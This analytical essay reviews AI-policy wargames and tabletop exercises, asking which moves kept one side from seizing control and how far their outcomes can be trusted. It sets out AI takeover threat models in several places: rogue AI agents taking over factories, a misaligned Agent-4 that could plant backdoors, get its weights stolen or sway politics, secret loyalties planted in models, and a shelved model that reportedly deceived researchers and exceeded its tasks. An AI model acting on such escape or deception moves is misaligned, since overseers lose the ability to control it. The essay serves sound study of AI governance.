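Each exercise has two turns. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of options their staffs have supposedly prepared. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so good advice in the first turn can't prevent what happens in the second. No one plays Congress, the courts, the AI companies or China, so only the other advisers can object if a player proposes something drastic.

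### Two Moonshots: a company asks for help

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs.

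Players debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The report's key takeaways include several ways to help the companies but no proposal to take one over.

Help of this kind could still concentrate control. If the government gave one company money, power stations and classified data that its competitors could not get, its lead would grow and officials would find it harder to do without the company. The company in the scenario also had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because it based its case for support on its claim to have reached AGI. Players recognised that they needed to judge whether such claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to do so quickly.

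The players who came closest to supporting emergency powers thought that whoever reached AGI first would keep the advantage. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. If the loser can never catch up, any delay looks unacceptable, and a six-month approval would use up half the time China had allowed itself. But the same reasoning would justify bypassing almost any check on the president, and it assumes that AGI is close and that being first is decisive, both of which are uncertain.

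Other players worried more about the technology's safety than about falling behind, and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. So the players' views on who should hold power followed largely from what they expected AGI to do. How much time they thought they had depended on how they defined AGI.

### Robot Insurgency: who can switch everything off?

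The second scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. One group of 12 had only one official, and another group was made up entirely of officials.

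In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They considered isolating compromised data centres a "no-regret" option, meaning it made sense whoever was behind the attack. Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

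Isolating a data centre gives the government less power than taking it over, because the owner loses the use of the computers but the president does not gain it. Smith and colleagues list no proposal to nationalise a company or start a national AI project. But in all four runs, at least some players wanted plans to rapidly develop and deploy AI for cyberdefence. Those plans could draw the government and the leading labs much closer together.

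The government could not have done much of this alone. Private companies own most of these machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. Players also pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector, and that officials would need the owners of affected networks to tell them what the AI was doing. In these runs, dependence on companies limited the government at least as much as the law did.

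Players in two runs raised concerns about civil rights while discussing what the government should have done before the crisis, including whether to require shutdown switches in many networked products. Such switches would help in an emergency, but whoever controlled them, including an attacker who broke into the system, could also stop an opponent's cars or a city's water pumps. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the software was compromised. If each switch had to be operated in person, a president would also find it much harder to turn off a whole city from Washington.

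Players raised these concerns while planning ahead, and the timing may matter. When an AI is taking over factories, an adviser who asks about civil rights may seem to be wasting time. Two runs out of four are too few to show that a crisis stops players from raising such objections, but RAND could test this by asking every group about the same switch before and during the attack.

Players in two runs also disagreed about whether civilians should help destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the government might have to ask them to, much as in civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery. Neither run reached agreement. Asking civilians to help would have spread the use of force among many people instead of concentrating it in the government.

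Advice also depended heavily on who the players thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so whoever was trusted to identify the attacker, which in this scenario might well be an AI company, would have enormous influence over what the president did next.

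A related choice came up in a biological weapons scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 participants (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and states likely to misuse them. Restricting models leaves fewer people with access to powerful AI, while focusing on likely misusers requires more intelligence work and so strengthens intelligence agencies. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help under either approach.

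### When the state has already backed the company

RAND's European exercises begin roughly where Two Moonshots stops, after a government has put its money and reputation behind an AI developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a publicly funded developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

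The company gained a good deal of protection from its own government without seizing anything. The ministers had a clear reason to act against the company, but doing so would have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a company they regarded as a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on whatever risk assessments the developer chose to give them.

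Players discussed restricting access to the model. They also wanted officials to have the technical ability to evaluate AI risks independently, and they saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. This leverage works best if the government sets the conditions before it pays. Once a minister has called a company a national champion, the company may reasonably doubt the minister's threats to cut off its money.

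In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. This weakened both the first company and the government, which could no longer control access by pressuring one developer. The release was close to the opposite of a centralising move, because it spread the technology widely, including to criminals. It also left the ministers with even fewer ways to deal with the attacks.

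### Warsaw: campaigners against governments in a hurry

In the Warsaw exercise, 19 animal advocates divided up the roles of governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative-protein companies, campaigners, funders and the media, and played four rounds in three hours.

The story began in January 2029, under a fictional Vance administration. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and across parts of Africa. Campaigners launched large protests against it in several African regions, but consumers cared much more about cheap, reliable food. An undercover investigation in China also failed.

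American campaigners faced a government willing to act quickly against them. In the first round, it banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order. Meat-industry lobbyists then persuaded it that animal groups were harming the economy. Some groups and foundations had their charitable status frozen or removed, and major funders stopped supporting animal-rights organisations. One donor responded to the government's actions by trying to assassinate the president. An early coalition between more moderate and more radical groups helped some of them survive.

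The most revealing episode about control was a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company, who were protesting against the use of its technology in animal farming. They succeeded for a short time. After the second round, American labs achieved AGI. The company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

This is a mild in-game example of the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see in AI that replaces soldiers and staff. The strikers wanted better treatment for chickens and were not refusing to take part in a coup, but people who refuse illegal orders would lose their leverage in the same way.

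The growing risk of war also shaped the outcome. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China sped up its own chip production and made a deal with the European Union for components. The two sides agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food, and by the last turn the world seemed to be heading for a third world war. Governments worried about feeding their people had little interest in animal welfare, although several invested in alternative proteins to make the food supply more secure.

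Nobody controlled the world when play stopped, since the two great powers were still rivals. Within the United States, though, the executive had gained a lot of power over companies and charities. The players noticed how easily it reversed earlier commitments without being held accountable.

The European Union resisted more successfully than the campaigners. It blocked imports of Golden Wing chicken, and China offered a cage-free version in response. Europe had a market that China wanted, while the protesters in Africa were asking people to give up cheap food. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, are more hopeful about groups outside government, partly because of five RAND exercises. But many of the groups they have in mind, such as insurers, investors and major customers, also have something AI companies want.

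The campaigners' defeat is limited evidence of how a real campaign would fare. Animal advocates also played the governments, so the crackdown shows what they expect from a hostile administration. Some players thought the animal groups were badly prepared. The format also put them at a disadvantage, because a campaign that takes years to change public opinion can't succeed in four rounds, while an executive order takes effect at once.

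### The Endgame: a war and an unfinished coup

About 40 people in Berkeley played three rounds of The Endgame, a game designed by D. Scott Phoenix. Teams of three played AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. Others played "The Public", "The AI" and "Capital", which represented investors. Phoenix planned to present the game to AI executives at a conference later that week.

Players had no budgets or scores to limit them. A team could announce that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and the game master decided what happened. This kept the rules short, but it made a team's power depend on what it thought to ask for and what the game master would allow. One player who had also taken part in an AI Futures Project game found this frustrating in both games, because neither game master had time for more than quick rulings.

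The United States and China went to war early in the game. The public team spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to mount some kind of coup against the US government. The game ended with the coup unresolved, so it was unclear who would govern the United States.

An uprising like this could break up concentrated power or concentrate it in new hands. Many people would have shared control if the public had won and held elections, but if the three players representing the public had kept the government for themselves, a small group would have ruled in everyone's name. The rules made it hard to tell these outcomes apart, because three people who can coordinate in a whisper are a poor model of more than 300 million people. A real public would have to organise while the government watched, and many people would probably support the president.

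It was also unclear who could have ended up in control through the AI, because some players did not know whether the AI team represented a superintelligence with its own goals, which would lead to AI rule, or people misusing a powerful system, which would lead to rule by whoever had it. A facilitator who wants to record endings would need to settle what the AI team represents before play begins.

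### What recurs, and what happened only once

Conflict between the United States and China appeared in almost every design. It was part of the plot in Two Moonshots, so it is hardly a finding there. The Warsaw exercise is better evidence, because its organisers wanted to talk about animals and would try to steer players away from the AI race if they ran it again. But they had adapted the AI 2027 format, with advice from the AI Futures Project, so the exercise was not an independent test.

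Players without advanced AI or the powers of a major state also repeatedly had little influence. Phoenix dropped the European Union from The Endgame after the people playing it had little to do, and Intelligence Rising's designers had earlier dropped weaker actors in much the same way. But in Warsaw the European Union got China to change its product, because the game included trade. An actor can therefore look powerless because the designer left out some of its real powers.

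RAND's American and European players both depended on companies to tell them what an AI could do. This problem seldom arises in Intelligence Rising, where a government may not know about secret research but can read the technology tree as well as anyone. The game simplifies the technical questions, so it probably makes governments look more capable of supervising a company than they would be in reality.

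Only The Endgame had a popular uprising, and only Warsaw had a government that ordered a company to fire workers whom AI had made replaceable. Nationalisation was a familiar move in Intelligence Rising and occurred in an AI 2027 run, but RAND's published findings describe support for companies and cooperation with them. The difference may be because real officials are more cautious than other players, or because RAND's players discuss a list of options that someone else wrote. Adding a government takeover to that list in half the runs would help show which explanation is right.

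## Which interventions kept one side from taking control, and at what cost?

In Intelligence Rising, players losing the race to RTAI seem to have attacked the leader more often than they reached an agreement with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report attacks by the runner-up in "quite a few games", but agreements to slow down or build RTAI jointly in only a few. Either an attack or an agreement could keep one side from taking control, but attacks could start wars, and at least one party to an agreement usually cheated.

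### Attacking the leader

The facilitators call runners-up who attacked the other side "bad losers". The attacker was usually a whole bloc, such as China with Tencent or the United States with Microsoft, and it attacked when it learned from published research or spies that the other side was getting close. In one of the paper's examples, China and Tencent find out that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project, or at least to be able to steal the technology if Alphabet succeeds. Other runners-up used military force near the end of the game.

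Attacks can stop one side from taking control because RTAI depends on data centres, researchers and networks that an enemy can reach. But the damage also made a safe ending less likely, and according to the facilitators, military conflict never improved the end of a game. Teams lost computing capacity, talent and safety research, and had a strong reason to rush whatever they had into use. Even if a war stopped one side, everyone could still face an AI that nobody had had time to make safe.

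The attacker can also end up in control. In the online game that ended with China ruling the world, China's attack on Alphabet started a war that left China with no serious rival.

Losing players felt justified in using force because they saw the winner's AI as a threat to their state's existence. China's players were also more likely to use force if two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about a real war over AI, particularly one that begins when a state believes its rival is about to deploy.

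Secrecy probably made such attacks more likely. The facilitators noticed that a visible military build-up could be less destabilising than a hidden build-up of cyber power. Rivals who see a threat growing have time to match it or negotiate. If they discover it in the last turn, they may feel they have to attack at once.

### Treaties and secret cheating

A treaty can stop a race without destroying anything. But teams often negotiated only at the end, when the American and Chinese players had little time and usually couldn't agree on terms. If they did rush to an agreement, someone often broke it, and the game could end with cyber attacks or fighting.

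In the defection check, facilitators secretly ask each party whether it is complying with the treaty or cheating. They also tell it how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties have put into verification. The team that cheated was usually one with a lot of AI research capacity. Cheating by such a team is the worst kind, since a team with little research capacity could break the treaty without getting anywhere near RTAI.

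The check resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team values winning alone at 100, a treaty that everyone keeps at 60 and getting caught cheating at 20, and expects the others to comply. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it, cheating is worth 76 on average, so the team cheats. If they have a 50% chance, cheating is worth 60, the same as keeping the treaty. With these numbers, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheating to make keeping the treaty the better choice.

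How much the team values the treaty matters just as much. If the team expects the treaty to leave it at a rival's mercy, it might value the treaty at only 30, and inspectors would need about an 88% chance of catching the team. If the treaty protects the team's government and values, the team might value it at 80, and any chance above 25% would be enough.

This helps explain why the facilitators came to think a good outcome often requires guaranteeing each state's autonomy. With such a guarantee, the runner-up has less reason to cheat or attack.

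But a guarantee is hard to agree to, because each leader must accept that a form of government they oppose may last indefinitely. Agreement would be hardest where a state already wants someone else's territory. The facilitators mention Russia's annexations, China's position on Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas, and they don't know whether the dangers of AI would make such disputes easier to settle. A guarantee would also have to make it impossible for the winner to break its promise, which would take the unprecedented cooperation on technical safeguards described earlier.

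American elections could undo an agreement even if nobody had planned to cheat, usually when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. The facilitators say these changes of president tended to end badly for the world, and could do more damage late in the game if AI had become a major political issue.

In a five-turn game with an election every second turn, a treaty signed in the first turn has to last through two elections. If each election had even odds of changing the party in power, the chance of at least one change would be 75%. Signing the treaty later means it has to last through fewer elections, but leaves less time to set up inspections.

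Gruetzemacher and his co-authors still think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and eventually signing treaties that let inspectors check companies as well as states.

### Pausing before the most advanced AI

Some players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these pauses frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe, because they left time to check that the AI was safe, but that such caution is perhaps less realistic. The facilitator offered teams that were ready to deploy RTAI the chance to wait, but no team ever did so out of concern for safety.

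The two findings are compatible because teams make the decisions at different points in the game. A team that pauses early gives up only research it hasn't done yet, and its rivals may be pausing too. By the time the facilitator makes the offer at the end, the team already has a system that could win the game, and another team may be about to deploy its own.

Suppose two teams have systems that are each 70% likely to be safe, and that waiting one turn would raise this to 90%. If both deploy now, there is a 49% chance that both systems are safe. If only one team waits, the chance rises to 63%, but by then its rival may control everything. If both wait, it rises to 81%, but neither can be sure that the other will wait.

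In the online game, China's player could spend years on safety because nobody was left to overtake China. So a team may be most willing to be careful once it has won, and the most careful endings may also be among those where power is most concentrated.

The evidence that pauses often lead to good results is thin. Few games had an agreement to slow down, so the good results may come from a handful of groups that were probably already more cooperative. A pause also gives a team with a secret project time to get ahead. Because a game covers only about a decade, a pause that starts late may simply last until the game ends, as may have happened with the American-led pause in the game Thomas Kwa played.

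In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, though sometimes only from the middle of the game. The facilitators suspect that some teams did so because of their players' own views and others did so cynically, to gain soft power. These teams often helped steer the game towards safer deployment, but they could not guarantee a good ending without the other teams' cooperation.

### Who could intervene at all?

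The teams that could attack, sign a treaty or pause either did advanced AI research or had authority over those doing it. The early free-form games also included actors with neither, but those actors seldom changed the outcome. The designers think this is why a game with so few teams can still produce a plausible story, but they would like to see a full-scale wargame with many more actors.

The facilitators also think that people outside the leading companies and governments will need to do more than inform and lobby powerful actors. They think that finding out what influences those actors and changing their incentives may matter most.

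An outsider has the most influence if it can withhold something a powerful actor needs. The European Union withheld access to its market in the Warsaw game, and the AI withheld its research after a president took over its company. Outside teams in the free-form games may have had less to withhold, or may not have thought of withholding it.

### A president without AI: the Brennan Center's exercises

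Exercises that did not involve AI show more clearly how people within a country can restrain its leader. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran five tabletop exercises about an authoritarian president. The scenarios drew on Donald Trump's public statements about a possible second term. According to the Center's description, quoted in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, the 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and veterans of Trump's first administration. Many played roles they had once held. For example, former senators played senators, and retired four-star generals played generals.

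The president's team won easily in two of the five games by acting on many fronts at once, according to *How to harden our defenses* (2024) by Barton Gellman, a journalist who helped lead the project.

In one exercise, the president wanted to use troops against protesters. Senior officers resisted, citing a law that bars federal troops from civilian law enforcement. The president then fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to a Guardian report quoted by Swanson (2024), the other chiefs lost their jobs too, and their replacements were willing to do as the president wished.

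Another general warned that calling up every state's National Guard would use about half of the forces set aside for emergencies abroad. The president eventually dropped the full call-up but still sent in soldiers, under orders the defense secretary had worded so that they did not look illegal. The generals obeyed, though they had at least headed off talk of lethal measures. A roll of two 20-sided dice determined that the soldiers and protesters would mostly avoid bloodshed.

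The organisers had not expected a Republican governor to object. In Peach Pundit's *How Federalism Could Stave Off An Authoritarian President*, the retired state legislator who played the governor says he told the Democratic governor his plan before play began. He then asked Republicans in Congress to negotiate a crime bill that would give the states more money for police. The Democrats agreed on condition that the president did not invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops within the country. All the president's military advisers recommended the deal, but the president turned it down.

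Later, the president asked him, as the governor of Texas, to send his Guard to California. He refused, saying his troops were busy at the border. The president's team tried to bring false criminal charges against him, but the game master would not allow it.

This episode shows how a governor could obstruct a president, but it's weak evidence of how many governors would do so. The player had set out to show that federalism could work, and he thought the scenarios caricatured Republicans. The organisers questioned him over lunch because they had expected governors to be more compliant. In June 2025, the real president called at least 2,000 National Guard members into federal service. *Federal Troop Deployments to Quell Civil Unrest* (2025), from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares such deployments with the center's earlier exercises.

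### Which checks depended on people who could refuse?

In The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, Rosa Brooks, who also helped lead the Brennan Center project, lists what slowed the president. In several exercises, government employees kept asking about logistics, budgets and legal authority. In one, governors of both parties resisted federal control of their National Guard units. A plan to detain millions of migrants failed because the money and infrastructure were too hard to find.

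Other checks worked poorly. The courts were slow and mostly let the president proceed, and when they tried to stop him, he sometimes ignored them. Brooks writes in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that large protests backfired because the president's players portrayed peaceful marches as riots and used them to justify mass arrests. The opposition had no leader and could not agree on tactics.

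Most of the checks that held depended on people who could refuse or at least work slowly, and how long they held depended on whether the president could replace those people. Career prosecutors who resisted bringing baseless charges were soon gone, and the attorney general found others to do the job. Governors are harder to remove because voters choose them. The main exception is the shortage of money and infrastructure, which would have limited even a president whom everyone obeyed.

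Gellman doubts that any president could find enough loyal and capable people to fill the thousands of positions such plans require. Forethought's researchers expect advanced AI to remove this limit, and they think strikes and civil disobedience could also lose their force.

Suppose an order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65%. If ten copies of the same AI do those jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance of a refusal drops to about 10%. But if the AI does refuse, all ten jobs stop at once. The president would have no willing colleague to turn to and would have to retrain the AI or find another one.

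The Intelligence Rising facilitators have a similar concern, based on the history of nuclear weapons. They cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented a nuclear war. Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI in that position would refuse only if somebody had prepared it to.

Gellman suggests a similar kind of preparation, in which supporters of constitutional government would ask officials, organisations and executives to promise in advance to take specific lawful actions if a president crosses certain lines. Those who promised might find it easier to act under pressure.

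### The proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Forethought's proposals would build similar commitments into AI systems and the institutions that use them. Developers would add rules against helping with a coup to their models' specifications and their contracts with governments. An AI that does research would refuse to help anyone get around security or give an AI system a secret loyalty. Other proposals aim to keep any one person from controlling too much AI.

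No published account of the games describes a full test of any of these safeguards. The table compares each proposal with the closest thing players tried.

| Proposal | Did a reported game try it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems refuse to help with a coup | Partly: the AI in "Optimal China" put human rights above its operator's instructions | It would not help violate human rights, but the AIs still won |
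| Independent groups test models, and auditors look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code | No: Intelligence Rising teams rarely gave priority to audits of any kind | Untested |
| Security is strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives | Only against outsiders, when companies and governments pooled their cyber defences | Thieves sometimes succeeded anyway |
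| Developers share information about their AI, and governments hire people who can check it | RAND's players wanted both, but their exercises end with advice | Untested |
| Several independent groups have access to the most capable AI | Partly: the public had access for some of "Optimal China" | It did not change the outcome |
| Militaries buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup | No | Untested |
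| Governments avoid a single central AI project, or protect it against a coup | Players often did the opposite, through nationalisation and partnerships | Coordination improved, but no account shows whether safeguards could restrain the leader |

The partial tests provide little evidence about coups. "Optimal China" ended with the AIs in control, so it is better evidence about AI takeover than about whether wider access would stop a president. Pooled cyber defences keep out foreign hackers, but a chief executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty already works inside the company. The military proposal may matter most where a small force is enough to seize power. Forethought's researchers point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A president with the loyalty of a small part of the army's robots might therefore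 be able to seize power even if several companies had supplied the rest.

Auditing for secret loyalties would be fairly easy to add to a game. A company's player could secretly tell the facilitator that the AI is loyal to the chief executive, while the government's players decide how much to spend on audits. But the facilitator would have to decide how likely an audit is to succeed, and nobody knows how likely that is for real systems. Forethought expects detection to be very difficult if the developer is far ahead of the people checking its work.

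A leader could also remove the safeguards before seizing power. One president in the Brennan Center's exercises fired inspectors general, senior federal workers and several generals, so checks within the executive branch may disappear when they are most needed. Forethought's researchers accept that this could happen to many of their proposals, but they think a leader could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and contract terms that the technology itself enforces. They also expect that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

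One proposal is for governments and companies to agree on safeguards against coups now, while powerful people still don't know who would benefit from one and so have reason to protect themselves from one another. Governments would then have to keep paying attention. In some games of Intelligence Rising, governments took strong action on AI safety early but moved on to other goals in later turns, when the technology was becoming more dangerous.

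## How far can these outcomes be trusted?

Whether a pause or a treaty works in one of these games depends partly on who wrote the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the rules of Intelligence Rising, ran the games and reported the results, and they acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. For example, they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. This is some evidence about how players behave, since those in government could have acted early and mostly didn't, but the designers had already decided how much acting late would hurt a government.

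The three facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. These recruits probably share many of their assumptions, for example about how hard it is to nationalise an American company.

### Players from the same circles

Groups usually found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, so many players were already interested in AI risk. They also tended to be young, well educated and affluent. Players with technical backgrounds often focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A group of engineers might therefore produce fewer nationalisations than a group of officials, even under the same rules.

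This bias doesn't weaken every finding equally. People who worry about AI safety should be more willing than most to hold back a dangerous system, yet no team did so at the last step. That finding goes against the players' own views, so it is more convincing than one that matches them, such as the appearance of a champion of AI safety in almost every game.

Having Western players portray China is a separate problem. The facilitators describe China's teams as relatively rational and typically more predictable than the American ones. This may be partly because only the American team had to face elections, but players who know little about Chinese politics may also default to playing a generic, sensible government. Specialists on China could check for this default fairly easily by reading the logs of a few games and marking the moves they find implausible.

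### Where a game starts and what its rules reward

Some games begin when one side is already close to winning. "Optimal China" started about nine months before superintelligence, which left no time to build up a rival company or pass a law that takes longer than that. A game that starts that late can show how people behave in a crisis, but not whether they could have avoided it.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a role-play for a company retreat, is set in the world of AI 2027. One company starts with the best models, the most talent and the most compute, while its safety-focused rival is running out of money. In each of six rounds, the five teams get two minutes for open discussion, two for private talks and two to submit their actions. They have 36 minutes in total to respond to an intelligence explosion, and the company that starts ahead has a good chance of finishing ahead.

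*Contrary Sim* also assigns teams their goals. The American team must stop anyone else, including its own AI labs, from gaining unchecked power, and a coalition of European and allied governments must prevent any single actor from dominating. Intelligence Rising creates nearly the opposite incentive, because a team can win by building a crushing lead. If fewer games of *Contrary Sim* ended with power concentrated, the assigned goals alone might explain the difference.

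Dice rolls decide many endings in *Intelligence Rising*, so the odds chosen for the final safety roll strongly affected how many games ended well. *Contrary Sim* has no dice, and under its rules success is supposed to depend on strategy and negotiation. But an AI game master decides what every action achieves, so a team can still lose because the game master misjudged its plan.

### Which games people hear about

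Confidentiality limits what we know about some of the most useful games. Jake Sullivan's White House exercises had real officials as players, but he would not disclose the outcomes. Thomas Kwa could describe "Optimal China" but not say which role he played, so readers can't tell whether he won or lost.

People also prefer to retell striking games. The fullest account of a concentrated ending in Intelligence Rising is of the online game in which China came to rule the world, and nobody has described an uneventful tie in similar detail. The accounts also depend on memory, and the facilitators found it harder to follow the whole story in online games, where players sent private messages and talked in several video chats at once.

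Selective reporting can distort a rate badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 43 games (23%) ended with one side in control, and that facilitators filled in the form after 7 of those 10 games and after 10 of the other 33. They would have 17 forms, the number they actually have, and 7 of the 17 (41%) would be from games that ended with one side in control. Collecting more forms in the same way wouldn't correct the distortion.

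### The defenders' reply: options, not probabilities

The organisers accept many of these criticisms, but say that games are meant to explore what could happen and how people might react, not to measure how likely it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this with scenario planning, which prepares people for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. The best-known example is Shell, which used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than most of its competitors, without needing to know how likely a crisis was. But Shell may not be representative, because companies whose scenarios turned out to be useless rarely become famous case studies.

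On this view, a single game can be valuable. The administration that took over an AI company found that the AI refused to work for it, a problem that real officials may not have considered. One game is enough reason for planners to consider that problem, as long as the facilitator's rulings were reasonable.

I expect most critics to accept that games are useful for exploring what might happen, but the organisers also make claims about what works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that pausing frequently led to better outcomes and that nationalisation gave players the greatest chance of winning. They also advise governments to prepare for nationalisation. That advice depends on how often nationalisation worked, so the organisers can't defend it by saying that games are only for exploring.

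### Moves that nobody made

Games are much weaker evidence about what people or AIs won't do. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee shuts down Agent-4, the misaligned AI. A reader on LessWrong asked why Agent-4 hadn't prepared for this. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or interfered in politics, for instance by revealing wrongdoing by committee members who favoured caution.

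Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought the backdoor and the theft might be riskier for the AI than political influence, but called the objection the best the team had received.

Players may have thought of these moves and rejected them as bad ideas, or they may never have thought of them. If each group had a 5% chance of thinking of a particular move, 25 independent groups would all miss it 28% of the time. The real chance that every group would miss it is probably higher, since players who have read the same forecasts tend to overlook the same things. A superhuman AI might also find moves that no human player would.

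The AI Futures Project has since found at least one of the missing moves plausible. In its story about competing AIs, Agent-4 arranges to be stolen by Chinese hackers, much as the reader had suggested.

No published account appears to describe a human power grab in which a player secretly made an AI loyal to one executive. This doesn't show that real executives wouldn't try it. Players may not have known it was possible, or may have done it in a game that nobody wrote up.

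### What a count of endings could show

Suppose someone did publish a list of endings, and one side finished in control in 10 of 25 independent games (these counts are invented). The observed rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 61%, so one side might take control in most games or in only about a fifth of them.

Finding no concentrated endings wouldn't rule them out either. If they occurred in just under 7% of games, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 43 independent games.

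The games probably aren't independent, because one facilitator's games are likely to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent games would carry the same information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of games, *m* is the number per facilitator and *r* is the correlation between endings under the same facilitator. With 43 games split evenly among three people, *m* is about 14.3. If *r* is 0.1, the 43 games provide about as much information as 18 independent games. The value of 0.1 is also invented, since nobody has measured the correlation.

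| Invented record | Games' effective number | Rates that fit the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 concentrated endings in 25 games | 25 | About 21% to 61% |
| 17 in 43, all independent | 43 | About 25% to 56% |
| 17 in 43, three facilitators, correlation 0.1 | 18 | Roughly 17% to 64% |
| None in 43, all independent | 43 | Up to about 7% |
| None in 43, three facilitators, correlation 0.1 | 18 | Up to about 15% |

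At this correlation, even a thousand games run by the same three people would provide less information than 30 independent games. If ten facilitators had shared the original 43 games, those games would have provided about as much information as 32 independent ones. An organiser who wants a reliable rate should therefore look for more facilitators before scheduling more sessions.

### Did 2026 go the way the games did?

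Real events are another check on these outcomes. Two from 2026 are directly relevant to what players did: a government restricted a company's AI, and a company held back its own AI.

On 2 June, a US executive order on AI stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Ten days later, the Commerce Department banned non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two advanced models from Anthropic. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The day after the ban, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the ban within three weeks of imposing it.

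The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains why the order worked as a blanket ban. American citizens could still use the models in theory, but Anthropic could hardly have separated them from everyone else at short notice, and some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreigners. Some people think the motive was Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others see the order as an escalation of Anthropic's quarrel with the administration over military use.

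This supports the view that a government can override a leading AI company, and suggests that some games make doing so too hard. In Intelligence Rising, an American takeover usually had to get past Congress or a legal challenge. Here, the Commerce Department used export controls, and Anthropic had withdrawn the models before Congress or a court had much time to react. A facilitator who applied the same checks to every government action would have missed how quickly officials can use powers they already have.

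But the order doesn't confirm what the games suggest about nationalisation. The government stopped people from using the models, but it didn't take over the company, its staff or its computers. It also backed down quickly, and we don't know how much the company influenced that decision.

The longer-term effect may matter more. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's new framework for AI models as licensing in practice. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. If Conner is right, the executive has gained a lasting say over what companies release. That would centralise power, but much more gradually than players usually try to near the end of a game.

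The other event seems to contradict the games. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. No team in Intelligence Rising ever held back RTAI because it fell short on safety.

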